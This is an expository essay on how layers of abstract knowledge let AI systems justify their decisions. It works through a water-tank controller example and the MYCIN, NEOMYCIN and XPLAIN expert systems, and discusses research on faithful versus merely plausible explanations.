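# How layers of abstract knowledge can justify an AI system's decisions

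## What it means to justify a decision, and what a layer of knowledge is

An artificial intelligence system can explain a decision by reporting the steps that led to it, or by using more general knowledge of the subject to show why those steps were reasonable. Researchers took up the second kind in the 1970s and 1980s, when doctors and engineers began to consult programs built from hand-written rules. Neural networks have made this kind of explanation harder because nobody wrote their rules. One approach arranges knowledge in layers, from raw data at the bottom to general principles at the top, so that the upper layers supply reasons for what happens in the lower ones.

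The tank is 2.2 m deep and fills through an inlet valve. A controller reads the water depth once a minute. It reads 1.82 m, then 1.85 m, and closes the valve. Four layers of knowledge support that decision.

| Layer | Content | Link to the layer beneath |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings | 1.82 m, then 1.85 m | The sensor measures the water |
| Qualitative value | "high and rising" | Any depth above 1.80 m counts as high; a reading larger than the last counts as rising |
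| Rule | "close the valve when high and rising" | The qualitative value matches the rule's condition |
| Principle | "inflow above outflow raises the level" | An engineer derived the rule from the principle |

A knowledge layer is a set of statements at one level of abstraction, linked to sets at higher and lower levels. A qualitative value is a description used in place of an exact number. A principle is a general statement from which one can derive more specific rules.

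In its exact form, the tank's principle is that the water level rises at a rate equal to inflow minus outflow, divided by the surface area of the water. If the surface is 2 square metres and the level rises 3 cm in a minute, 60 litres more flowed in than out. The qualitative version keeps only the sign of that difference, which is enough for the rule.

To derive the rule from the principle, the engineer also needs the goal of keeping the tank from overflowing. The principle is only a fact about water, and someone who wanted the tank to overflow could use it equally well. The top layer therefore holds two principles, a causal law and a safety goal.

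### Traces and justifications

Suppose an operator asks why the valve closed. The controller could print the two readings, the value "high and rising", the rule that matched and the command to the valve. That printout is a trace, a record of the steps a system took to reach a decision. A justification is an account of why those steps were reasonable, given more general knowledge. Here, the justification would be that the tank must not overflow, the level rises only while inflow exceeds outflow, and closing the inlet stops the inflow. The trace doesn't help an operator who suspects that the rule itself is a mistake, because it only repeats the rule.

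The distinction comes from *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983), a paper on a program that advised doctors about doses of a heart drug. Swartout reserved the word "justification" for explanations of why a system's actions are reasonable in terms of the principles of its subject. Programs of the time could not give such explanations because, he argued, they could work without the principles. A cook can likewise bake a good cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. The people who design a program reason from principles, but they put only the result into the program. In the tank's case, the engineer's derivation stays in a notebook and the controller stores only the final result.

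Keravnou and Washbrook (1989), in *What is a deep expert system?*, found the same gap across first-generation expert systems, programs that applied specialist knowledge to a narrow task. Those built from rules explained their decisions by replaying the rules that had fired, usually without the reasons for those rules. MYCIN, a medical program that could show its rules but not the reasons for them, is the standard example.

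### Faithful explanations and ones that merely sound right

Imagine a second controller on the same site that displays "level high and rising" whenever it closes its valve. A timer inside it shuts the valve at two in the afternoon, when the tank happens to be nearly full on most days. The message is convincing and usually true, but the water level played no part in closing the valve.

An explanation is faithful when it describes what actually produced the decision. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but not faithful. Their example is a judge who sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the program made the forecast.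 They also argue that people's ratings cannot show whether an explanation is faithful, because ratings measure plausibility. Anyone who could tell that an explanation was faithful just by reading it would already understand the system and would not need the explanation.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that a model's decision process is not directly observable, so researchers rely on proxies, each with its own assumptions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a practical proxy, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the system will do on related inputs. The timer's displayed explanation fails this test. If the water stands at only 1.40 m at two o'clock, an observer who believes the display will expect the valve to stay open, but it closes. The test depends on choosing such a case, because on ordinary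 afternoons the false explanation predicts the valve's behavior correctly.

Other proxies remove parts of the input, and their results can contradict each other. Suppose the first controller has two depth sensors, A and B, and closes the valve if either one shows high and rising water. Both do, but an explanation cites only A. If we keep only A's readings, the valve still closes, so the cited evidence was sufficient. If we remove A's readings, the valve still closes because of B, so the decision did not depend on the cited evidence. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that standard versions of these two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. In their view, the general idea of faithfulness leaves the choice of test open, and the intended use of the explanation has to narrow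 it. Their case study is American consumer credit, where a lender who refuses a loan must state the principal reasons, and those reasons must reflect the real basis of the decision.

Jacovi and Goldberg would replace the yes-or-no verdict on whether an explanation is faithful with measures of how faithful it is, for which systems and on which inputs. Their reason is that an explanation only approximates the process it describes, so it leaves something out. That seems right for large networks, though a plain "no" is enough for the timer.

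An explanation can be faithful without justifying the decision, or the reverse. "It was two o'clock" faithfully explains the timer's decision to close the valve but doesn't justify it. "The water was high and still rising" would be a good reason to close the valve, but it is an unfaithful explanation because the timer didn't use the water level.

The first controller is a less obvious case, because its program compares numbers and matches a rule without using the principle, a causal law. But the engineer derived the rule from that law, and the rule closed the valve, so the law indirectly helped to produce the decision. If a technician had found the rule by trial and error, and a colleague had added the law to the manual afterwards, the argument would be equally sound, but it would misdescribe where the rule came from.

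### Symbols, learned numbers and two meanings of "layer"

The controller's rule is a symbolic representation, an expression with a fixed meaning that a person can read and a program can apply. Neural networks store what they have learned differently. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) describes them as simple units joined by weighted links. Each unit's activity depends on the weighted sum of the activities feeding into it, and a learning procedure adjusts the weights until the network gives appropriate outputs. A learned representation is the pattern of numbers a trained network uses to encode something about its input.

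A network for the tank could be as small as one unit. Suppose it has learned to multiply the new reading by 6 and the old one by −5, add the results, and close the valve when the total exceeds 1.95. An old reading of 1.82 m and a new one of 1.85 m give 11.10 − 9.10 = 2.00, so the valve closes, as it did under the rule. But the total is also 2.00 when the water is still at 2.00 m, or when it is at 1.70 m and has just risen 6 cm. Because the total mixes height with speed, nobody can tell from it alone whether the water is high or whether it is rising.

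Large networks have billions of weights, and Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that the procedures these networks learn in training have no obvious location in the network. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) describes a spectrum from a network's internal representations, which capture statistical structure well but are hard to inspect, to formal symbols with unambiguous meanings, which people often have to write by hand.

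"Layer" has a different meaning in neural networks. A network layer is one stage of computation, in which a bank of units takes numbers from the previous bank and passes new ones on. The designer usually sets the number of network layers before training. A tank network with four of them would not necessarily contain readings, qualitative values, rules and principles in that order. It might spread "high" over three layers, or blend "high" and "rising" in one, as the single unit does. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether a network contains a knowledge layer at all, and they have begun to do so by tracing the computation inside a language model as it makes a medical diagnosis.

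### Deep and shallow systems

In the 1980s, "deep" described the kind of knowledge a system held, whereas in "deep learning" it refers to the number of network layers. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, called a system deep when its knowledge represents the principles and theories underlying its subject. A shallow system, like the tank controller without its principle, stores associations, such as a link from a symptom to a disease, and reaches its conclusions in a few short steps.

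Deeper knowledge lets a system draw new inferences as well as give better explanations. If the valve is shut and the water keeps rising, a controller that holds the principle can infer that the valve leaks or that water is getting in some other way. A controller with only the rule can only try to close the valve again. Bobrow and colleagues included this use of the same knowledge for several purposes in their account of deep systems. They also reported that reasoning from first principles took so many small steps that the deep systems of 1986 were usually too slow for large practical problems, and only researchers used them.

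Keravnou and Washbrook said there was no accepted definition of a deep system. *What's In a Deep Model?* (1987) makes a similar point, then treats depth as something an engineer can vary, with examples from nuclear reactors and chemical plants. In *Structure of Medical Knowledge and Deep Reasoning*, Chandrasekaran, Stickler and Smith (1987) distinguished two kinds of knowledge that people had been calling deep. One is scientific first principles, which for the tank would mean the equations of fluid flow. The other is a qualitative model of how a device works, such as "inflow above outflow raises the level". The qualitative model is probably enough for most questions an operator would ask.

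Chandrasekaran and Mittal (1999), in *Deep versus compiled knowledge approaches to diagnostic problem-solving*, a reprint of a paper from the early 1980s, argued that deep knowledge was unnecessary because a designer can compile it into a structure that solves the problems in its range without consulting the original knowledge. For the tank, the designer would work through every combination of level and trend in advance and store a table of actions. A system using the table would close the valve in all the right cases, and would do so faster than one that reasoned from the underlying knowledge.

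This is hard to dispute as a point about performance, and Swartout concedes much the same with his cake recipe. But an operator who wants to know why the system made a decision won't find the reason in the table. And if a plumber fits a second inlet, the table doesn't show which entries depended on there being only one. Compiling knowledge discards the information needed to justify a decision, unless somebody also records how each entry was derived.

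### The problem and the mechanism

The vision researcher David Marr drew a different distinction, which is easy to confuse with knowledge layers because it also runs from the concrete to the abstract. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, Marr (1976) argued that we have to understand an information-processing system at several nearly independent levels. The top level is the computation itself, which depends on the problem. Below it are the algorithm, the mechanisms and the hardware. His example was the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. It has one mathematical theory, but a digital computer and an arrangement of lasers and photographic plates carry it out by quite different procedures. Marr thought the top level was both the most important and the most neglected.

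The later version, now standard, has three levels: computational, algorithmic and implementation. In *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), the computational question is what problem a system solves and why it solves that problem.

For the tank, the problem is to keep the water below the rim by cutting the inflow in time. The rule does that, and so does a floating ball on a lever that pushes the inlet shut, as in a toilet cistern. The ball stores no statements and has no knowledge layers, yet the principle explains why it is a good design. It is easy to explain a system's behaviour correctly in terms of principles, and such an explanation is no evidence that the system contains those principles.

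Griffiths and colleagues likewise argue that when a mind or network behaves in line with the rules of logic, it may be applying those rules or using a different mechanism that closely approximates them. Errors sometimes reveal the approximation. Ku and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4, a language model from 2023, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in written text. The accuracy of an ordinary counting procedure would not depend on how common the number is.

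### Four questions for any case

Whatever a system is built from, four questions bring out how far it can justify its decisions.

1. What are the layers? One should be able to state what each contains. For the rule-based controller this is easy. For the single trained unit, with its total of 2.00, there may be no separate qualitative layer to describe.

2. What links them? The tank uses a threshold, a match and a derivation. A principle printed beside a rule, with no derivation between them, may be true and still give the rule no support.

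3. Did the linked reasons produce the decision? The timer's display fails here. Finding that out takes a change in the conditions, such as low water at two o'clock, or a look inside the box.

4. Where does the justification stop? The tank's stops at a causal law and a goal. Why the tank must not overflow is a matter for the people who run the plant, and the controller holds no evidence that the law is true. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that trained models face this limit even when they predict perfectly and the explanations of them are perfectly faithful. Accurate prediction shows that a model's outputs match events, and a faithful explanation shows what the model relies on. Neither shows that the world works the way the model does. A network trained on the tank's history might predict high water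 from the time of day, and a faithful explanation would correctly report its reliance on the clock. To learn whether the clock has anything to do with filling the tank, somebody would have to consult the hydraulics, or open the inlet one morning and watch the level.

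## MYCIN: a medical program that could show its rules but not the reasons for them

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating certain infections, including meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. MYCIN stored its medical knowledge as about 400 rules. Each rule linked a list of conditions to a conclusion, usually with a number, called a certainty factor, for the strength of the conclusion. A factor of 1.0 meant the conclusion was definite.

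MYCIN chained these rules backwards from a goal. To find out which organisms might be causing a patient's meningitis, it collected every rule that drew a conclusion about that question and tried them one by one. A rule could apply only if all its conditions held, so each condition became a new goal with its own rules to try. When the program needed a fact from the doctor, it asked. The search was exhaustive. If a rule required the infection to be meningitis, MYCIN tried all its rules about the type of infection, including those that pointed to other types. *Additional Knowledge Structures*, a chapter by the program's builders, puts a typical consultation at 20 to 70 questions.

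### Three WHYs and Rule 543

A doctor could respond to any of these questions by typing WHY. The program then printed the rule that needed the information and the goal that rule served. Typing WHY again moved one link up the chain.

Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, reproduces a consultation in which the doctor does this three times. MYCIN has just asked whether the patient, J. Smith, is a compromised host, meaning someone whose defences against infection are weak. Its replies amount to this:

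1. The answer will help to settle whether Smith is immunosuppressed. By Rule 343, a patient who is not a compromised host is definitely not immunosuppressed.
2. That will help to settle whether Smith has received corticosteroids, drugs that damp down the immune system. By Rule 395, a patient who is not immunosuppressed has definitely not received them.
3. That will help to settle which organisms are causing the infection. By Rule 543, if a patient has bacterial meningitis, the only evidence so far is circumstantial, and the patient is receiving corticosteroids, then the cause may be *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1).

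The program added that it had already established every condition in Rule 543 except the one about steroids. The doctor then answered "no" to the original question. So Smith was not immunosuppressed and had not received steroids, and Rule 543 failed on its last condition. In a question session after the consultation, the doctor could ask how MYCIN had reached its conclusion about steroids, and it would cite Rule 395 and question 23.

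These answers faithfully report the rules the program used and the order in which it used them. But asking WHY repeatedly leads no further than Rule 543, which doesn't tell a doctor what steroids have to do with *E. coli*. The medical reason is that steroids impair the immune response, which lets bacteria that normally live in the body cause an infection. MYCIN contained part of that reason. The concept "compromised host" links steroids to these bacteria, and it appears in the question that started the exchange. However, the program used it only to rule out steroids without having to ask about them.

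### A tutor that rejected a good answer

Clancey encountered this gap when he tried to teach with MYCIN's rules. His doctoral dissertation (Clancey, 1979) describes GUIDON, a program meant to turn the consultation system into a tutor that would discuss cases with medical students. Experts had supplied the rules and MYCIN could display them, so most of the work seemed done.

*From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons* (Clancey, 1986) describes a session that changed Clancey's mind. A student suggested that a patient's meningitis might come from the bacterium *Neisseria* and gave the patient's age, 34, as the reason. GUIDON replied that the age was not evidence for *Neisseria*, yet MYCIN had a rule linking ages between 15 and 55 to that organism. MYCIN had not yet settled the rule's other conditions, so it had drawn no conclusion from the rule. The rule did not mark age as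 the medically important condition.

An even simpler rule had puzzled Clancey since 1975: if the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline, an antibiotic. Clancey understood every word and could not see why the rule was correct. The missing steps are these:

tetracycline in a young child → the drug binds to growing bone (chelation) → discoloured teeth → an undesirable change in the body → don't give tetracycline

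The rule includes only the first and last steps of the reasoning. As with the tank, justifying the rule requires a fact and a goal. The fact is that the drug binds to growing bone and teeth, and the goal is to avoid permanently blackening the child's teeth.

Clancey divided the knowledge missing from the rules into three kinds. *Strategy* is the plan for considering a rule at the right moment. *Structure* is the set of categories the plan uses to find the rule. *Support* is the reason the rule holds.

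| | Steroids rule (543) | Tetracycline rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | While listing possible causes, look for anything that widens the list | While choosing a drug, check for reasons against it |
| Structure | Taking steroids makes a patient a compromised host; the bacteria are unusual causes of meningitis | Age is a fact about the patient, not about the infection |
| Support | A weakened immune response lets bacteria already in the body cause infection | The drug binds to growing bones and teeth |

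A doctor's answer to "why?" may draw on any of the three. Asked about tetracycline, one doctor might describe the chemistry and another might say that doctors routinely check for contraindications before prescribing, but MYCIN could give neither answer.

### The strategy hidden in the order of the conditions

Rule 535, which concerns alcoholism, has five conditions: the infection is meningitis, only circumstantial evidence is available, the meningitis is bacterial, the patient is over 17, and the patient is an alcoholic. If all five hold, there is evidence for *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (0.3) or *E. coli* (0.2).

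Only the alcoholism is evidence for those bacteria. The age condition comes before it so that the program doesn't ask whether a small child drinks. The first three conditions appear in the same order in 40 rules, and they make MYCIN establish that there is meningitis, then that it is bacterial, before it considers particular bacteria. Working from general to specific diagnoses is a sensible plan, but it exists only in the order of the conditions. MYCIN treated all five conditions in the same way, so it could not explain the plan. It also did not contain the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

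MYCIN tried its rules in numerical order, and the numbers reflected when people had entered them. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982) calls this order "completely arbitrary". In one consultation the questions went from brain surgery to crowded housing, alcohol and hospital infections, with each question bearing on a different organism. If a doctor had asked why alcohol came up before steroids, the accurate answer would have been that someone had entered Rule 535 before Rule 543, which does not justify the order.

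NEOMYCIN (Clancey and Letsinger, 1981) was an attempt to repair this by taking the rules apart and storing their contents separately. A hierarchy of diseases held the fact that bacterial meningitis is a kind of meningitis. Separate screening rules covered matters such as children and alcohol. The strategy went into meta-rules (rules about how to use other rules), which contained no medical terms. When two diagnoses under consideration differ in some feature of the disease process, one meta-rule has the program ask a question that separates them.

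The paper follows a test case, a four-year-old called Mike with double vision, a headache and a stiff neck. NEOMYCIN soon listed both chronic meningitis and a brain abscess as possible diagnoses. Both are long-lasting infections of the central nervous system, but an abscess is confined to one place, so the program asked whether Mike had focal neurological signs, which would point to a problem in one part of the brain. The general rule about separating two diagnoses justifies that question, and the stored facts about abscesses and meningitis show how the rule applies to Mike.

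*Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System*, by Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, describes a new version of WHY built on top of this. It could explain why the program asked a question by citing a general principle of diagnosis. By 1986 NEOMYCIN had 75 meta-rules grouped into 29 tasks. Clancey and Tim Thompson then reused the diagnostic procedure in a program that looked for the causes of defects in cast iron, which is good evidence that the procedure was separate from the medical knowledge.

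Some of NEOMYCIN's strategy was still implicit. The program considered a disease's neighbours in the hierarchy before its subtypes, but Clancey points out that this preference existed only in the order of the meta-rules. NEOMYCIN therefore had the same flaw as MYCIN, but in its meta-rules, and there were far fewer of those to examine.

### Four kinds of support

Explaining why steroids point to *E. coli* requires the support for the rule, which separating out the strategy doesn't provide. Clancey found four kinds of support for MYCIN's rules.

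- **Identification.** The rule uses the properties of a class. An organism that is rod-shaped, gram-negative (a result of a staining test) and able to grow only without oxygen may belong to the genus *Bacteroides*.
- **Cause.** One thing brings about another, as when an earlier illness leads to a later one.
- **World fact.** Common knowledge is enough. A male patient is not pregnant.
- **Domain fact.** The rule follows from a medical definition. If a patient swallowed a drug that the gut absorbs poorly, the patient did not receive an adequate dose, because "adequate" means that enough of the drug is in the body.

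For three of these, naming the definition, property or everyday fact is enough explanation. Causal rules need more, and how much doctors can explain varies. Sometimes they understand the mechanism well. Sometimes they know which thing causes the other but not under what conditions, and sometimes they know only that the two occur together. Most of MYCIN's causal rules fall in the second group, so even a complete record of the medical knowledge behind them would have had gaps.

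Clancey's way of explaining a causal rule was to generalise it until it met something the reader already understood. The worked example is the leukopenia rule. If a complete blood count is available and the white cell count is below 2.5 units, the infection may come from *E. coli* (0.75), *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.5) or *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.5). The rule jumps from a laboratory number to three bacteria. Clancey filled in the steps:

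white cell count below 2.5 → leukopenia → immunosuppression → compromised host → infection by organisms normally found in the body → gram-negative rods and Enterobacteriaceae → *E. coli*, *Pseudomonas* and *Klebsiella*

The first part of the chain moves from a specific finding to a general principle. A count below 2.5 indicates leukopenia, a shortage of white blood cells. This step turns a number into a qualitative value, like "high" for the tank. Leukopenia is a form of immunosuppression, which is one way of being a compromised host. The general principle is a causal one, that organisms already living in the body can cause an infection when its defences are down. The rest of the chain narrows through classes of bacteria to the three named ones. MYCIN stored only the two ends of the chain and had no entry for "leukopenia".

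The same principle justifies the steroids rule, because steroids also suppress the immune system. Stating the principle explains more than printing the two rules, which look unrelated apart from naming the same bacteria. The chain shows why both conditions count as evidence for these bacteria, but not why *E. coli* gets 0.75 from a low white cell count and only 0.4 from steroids. The experts set those numbers. Clancey explains that the certainty factors in causal rules mix probability with a judgement about costs and benefits, including how important it is to consider a given organism when choosing a treatment.

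Generalising can also make a complicated rule readable. Rule 500 divides the protein level in spinal fluid into five bands and assigns certainty factors to three or four types of meningitis in each. An expert summed it up in one sentence: below 40, think of a virus; above 100, think of bacteria, fungi or tuberculosis. When asked to generalise further, the expert said that a low value suggests an acute process and a high value suggests a severe or long-term one. Finally, the expert explained that infection of the membranes stimulates the production of protein.

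Clancey then wrote a program to explain all 40 of MYCIN's diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis in this way. Bacterial infections tend to follow one script, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site of infection, multiplies and causes symptoms. In each rule, the program set aside the conditions that only controlled the search or screened out pointless questions. Usually one condition was left, which the program restated as a step in the script. For the alcoholism rule, it printed that alcoholism makes the patient a compromised host and lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs as the patient breathes in secretions. Readers had to know already that *Diplococcus* commonly lives in the mouth and can travel through the blood from the lungs to the brain's membranes.

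When two or more conditions remained, one was the evidence and the others limited when it applied. For instance, a rash of tiny red spots suggests *Neisseria* unless the patient has leukaemia, which could cause the rash by itself.

These explanations describe how a patient might have become infected, but MYCIN did not use the script to diagnose patients. The program's output is therefore a justification of the rules, not a trace of the diagnosis.

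### How much of the chain to show

Each step in a causal chain can itself be explained. For example, one can ask how tetracycline binds to bone, which ions take part and under what conditions. Clancey notes that the answers soon involve the theory of chemical bonds. Three years later he called such explanations a "bottomless pit".

His solution was to stop at concepts that the reader already accepts. Most people are satisfied to hear that tetracycline discolours children's teeth and don't ask why that is undesirable. The stopping point depends on who is asking and why. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) built a prototype that used the complexity and importance of each piece of knowledge to tailor its causal explanations to the user.

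Clancey argued from examples, whereas *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026) reports a test with readers. The test compared two ways to shorten an explanation produced by a logic program. *Removal* deletes a detail that makes no difference among the cases under consideration. *Clustering* merges details that lead to the same result, so that "lives in water" and "lives in mud" become "lives in water or mud".

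They also defined when such a simplification is safe. Let *P* be the program, *F* the facts of one case and *m* the simplification, and write *AS* for the answer sets, which are the solutions that a program yields. Then for every case *F* in a chosen set,

*m*(*AS*(*P* ∪ *F*)) = *AS*(*m*(*P*) ∪ *m*(*F*)).

Solving the full problem and then simplifying the answer must give the same result as simplifying the problem and then solving it. In their example, a flower has a scent if it has spiky leaves, needs water, and has a head larger than its leaves. All three flowers in the set have spiky leaves, so the explanation can omit that condition. The guarantee covers only that set, so the shortened program will wrongly conclude that a smooth-leaved flower has a scent if it meets the other two conditions.

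In the experiment, people recruited online learned to classify flowers, mushrooms and cacti. For each kind, they saw two positive examples with explanations, then judged six new cases without explanations. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups, whose explanations were full (19 people), clustered (19), reduced in detail (15), or both clustered and reduced in detail (44). The reported final sample is 99, but these group sizes add up to 97.

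People who saw clustered explanations classified the new cases more accurately than those who saw full ones (p = 0.009), and so did people who saw both changes (p = 0.016). The overall effect on accuracy was only just significant (p = 0.049). The group with both changes also answered faster than the groups with full explanations (p = 0.018) and clustering alone (p = 0.017). Saribatur and colleagues credit removal with the gain in speed. The comparison with clustering alone supports that, but they report no significant gain for removal alone over full explanations, and the removal-only group was the smallest. It seems safer to say that removal saved time for people who also had clustering.

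Neither change made people significantly more confident, and the groups did not differ in how useful they found the explanations. A researcher who only asked readers for their opinions would have missed the improvement.

The clustering result is more relevant to MYCIN. Grouping steroids and leukopenia as forms of immunosuppression is similar to clustering, and the experiment suggests that it should help people with cases they haven't seen. However, the participants saw only a list such as "water or mud", without a name for what the items share, and their explanations included no causal law. The experiment is evidence about how to shorten a trace, but it did not test whether adding a principle helps.

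### Whether doctors need the reasons

Physicians very often couldn't justify rules they believed and followed when Clancey asked them to. Some gave reasons, but so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had consciously taken. Clancey concluded that principles "don't drive the process of medical reasoning". An experienced doctor goes from the data to possible diagnoses by loose associations. Working through a causal model each time would be slow, and doctors can't check much of the model. For example, they often infer the route an organism took through the body from the diagnosis, so the route can't help them reach that diagnosis.

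MYCIN's builders left out the intermediate steps on purpose. According to *Additional Knowledge Structures*, they knew that some rules went from A to E and skipped B, C and D. They omitted such steps when including them would improve neither the treatment advice nor doctors' understanding of the program. That was a reasonable choice for a program that only physicians would use. According to the same chapter, doctors routinely prescribe a diuretic for heart failure without thinking about how it works. But if the patient doesn't respond, they do think about it, in order to find a second drug to give with the first.

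Clancey gives two similar examples. A doctor who knows that the rule against giving children tetracycline exists to protect their teeth will break it if no other drug might save a child. Meningitis caused by the fungus *Coccidioides* is usually associated with travel to the San Joaquin Valley, but unusual winds once carried the fungus to people in the San Francisco Bay Area who had never been to the valley. NEOMYCIN asked whether a patient had visited an affected area, and in Mike's case a "no" was enough to make its rules for *Coccidioides* fail. Someone who understood why the question mattered could have taken the winds into account.

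So the objection holds for routine diagnosis, where I would not expect principles to improve a program's performance. Principles matter when the program applies a rule to a case that the rule's writers did not foresee.

The objection also limits what a justification can tell us. The tank's engineer derived the rule from a law, but a doctor who contributed a rule to MYCIN may not have derived it from anything. Clancey allows that the causal model behind an expert's association may be incomplete, or that the expert may never have learned it. In that case there is no original reasoning to recover, and somebody has to construct the justification separately. The result can be satisfying but false. For example, medical students long remembered that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis by imagining that the bacteria eat the glucose. Biologists have since discredited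 that explanation, though the sign is still useful and the story still helps people remember it.

In a retrospective, *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) gave up the idea that support is an objective record of why a rule is correct, and preferred to call it a design rationale. People can produce any number of rationales for or against a rule as circumstances change, and a good one should record what was wrong with the previous version, given how people had been using it. He thought the division into strategy, structure and support was still valid.

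This goes too far for the chemistry of tetracycline, since the drug binds to growing bone whatever anyone's purposes are, but it is persuasive for the rest of the rule. Clancey's papers put the age limit at 8 in 1983 and at 7 in 1986 and 1993, and the facts about chelation don't support one number over the other. How heavily to weigh stained teeth against an infection is also a matter of judgement. A doctor who wanted to revise those parts of the rule would need to know who had chosen them and why.

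Finding the reasons for rules after they have been written is slow. Clancey needed many hours with the people who wrote MYCIN's rules to untangle those rules for NEOMYCIN. Swartout instead started from the reasons when he built XPLAIN, a drug-dosing program derived from medical principles.

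## XPLAIN: a drug-dosing program derived from medical principles

Digitalis is a heart drug that doctors first obtained from foxgloves. It strengthens the heartbeat and steadies some irregular rhythms, and in 1971 it was the fifth most prescribed drug in American pharmacies. But doctors can easily give too much of it. Swartout (1981), in *Producing Explanations and Justifications of Expert Consulting Programs*, puts the toxic dose at only about twice the effective dose, compared with about twenty times for aspirin. Studies from the early 1970s found signs of poisoning in as many as 20% of hospital patients on digitalis, and up to 30% of those patients died.

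One danger is that digitalis raises the heart's automaticity, the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. Several pacemakers working at once can set off ventricular fibrillation, a rhythm so disordered that the heart stops pumping properly. Low potassium or high calcium in the blood also raises automaticity, so a patient with either should get less digitalis.

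### The Digitalis Advisor

Pauker, Silverman and Gorry built the Digitalis Therapy Advisor at MIT in the 1970s. A doctor answered its questions about the patient, and the program lowered the dose for anything that made the patient sensitive to the drug. It revised its advice once the doctor reported how the patient had responded. Swartout later added routines that translated the program's code into English. For calcium, these routines printed that the program set a reduction factor to 0.75 and added high calcium to its list of reasons if the level was above 10 or the patient was receiving calcium intravenously, and otherwise set the factor to 1.00.

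This explanation was faithful because it came directly from the code, whereas a programmer who stores ready-made messages can change the code and forget to update them. But the explanation didn't mention automaticity. A doctor who asked why the program wanted the calcium level got a list of goals: begin therapy, check sensitivities, check sensitivity due to calcium. The programmer had left out the medical reason, as MYCIN's builders had.

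The translated code also included bookkeeping steps. For a patient with myxedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid, the program reported that it had added myxedema to one list, removed it from another, set a factor to 0.67 and added myxedema to a third list. A doctor had to infer from the factor that the program was reducing the dose.

In the spring of 1979, Swartout asked medical students and fellows to run the advisor and say aloud any questions that occurred to them. He answered in person and taped the sessions. He did not formally analyze the results, but the questions fell into three types.

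Some questions were about method. One user asked how the program had calculated its target for the amount of digitalis in the body, which seemed low. Translated code can answer that question. Other users wanted a justification, such as why the program recommended a temporary reduction. The patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis, but the advisor could not provide this reason. The remaining questions were about wording. When the program asked whether kidney function was "stable", one user wondered whether that included function that was abnormal but unchanging, which it did. XPLAIN was an attempt to answer the requests for justification and did not address the questions about wording.

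### A program that writes the program

Swartout proposed having a computer write the advisor from medical knowledge and record how it did so. Other researchers had already built automatic programmers, but nobody had used one to produce explanations. XPLAIN has five parts.

| Part | What it holds or does | For a different drug |
|---|---|---|
| Domain model | Facts about what causes what in the body | Someone writes a new one |
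| Domain principles | General methods for treating patients | Most can stay |
| Writer | Combines the facts and methods into a working program | Stays |
| Refinement structure | Records each step from the general goal to the finished code | The writer produces a new one |
| English generator | Turns parts of that record into sentences | Stays |

The split between facts and methods follows medical education, in which students spend two years learning how the body works and two more on the wards learning what to do about it. Part of the domain model looks like this:

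high calcium → increased automaticity → ventricular fibrillation

low potassium → increased automaticity → ventricular fibrillation

more digitalis → increased automaticity → ventricular fibrillation

more digitalis → slower conduction → slow heartbeat

The model marks ventricular fibrillation as dangerous but contains no advice about avoiding it. That comes from a domain principle called "anticipate drug toxicity", which consists of a goal, a rationale and a method:

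- **Goal:** anticipate the toxicity of a *drug*.
- **Rationale:** a *finding* causes a *dangerous change*, and more of the *drug* causes the same change.
- **Method:** if the patient has the *finding*, reduce the dose of the *drug*; otherwise keep the dose as it is.

The words in italics are blanks, which the writer fills by searching the causal model for everything that fits the rationale. High calcium and low potassium both fit when the drug is digitalis and the dangerous change is ventricular fibrillation. A high level of digitalis would also fit, so the principle has a condition that excludes the drug itself. Another condition prevents a finding that causes several dangerous changes from counting more than once. A third requires the finding and the drug together to be at least as dangerous as the sum of their separate effects.

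Each match gives the writer a copy of the method with its blanks filled in. The writer places both copies under "anticipate toxicity" in a tree of goals, then breaks them down until it reaches operations that the computer can carry out directly:

- Administer digitalis
  - Anticipate toxicity
    - If calcium is high, reduce the dose; otherwise keep it
      - Compare the calcium level with a threshold
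      - Multiply the dose by a constant
    - If potassium is low, reduce the dose; otherwise keep it
      - Compare the potassium level with a threshold
      - Multiply the dose by a constant

The lowest entries in the tree are the finished program, and the whole tree is the refinement structure. In one example, the patient's calcium level is 13, above the threshold of 11, so the program multiplies a dose of 0.25 by 0.8 to get 0.20.

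XPLAIN has the same knowledge layers as the water tank example. The calcium level of 13 is data, "high" is a qualitative value, the calcium check is a rule, and the rule follows from a principle and a causal law. Unlike the tank's engineer, XPLAIN's writer stores the rule's derivation where the English generator can use it.

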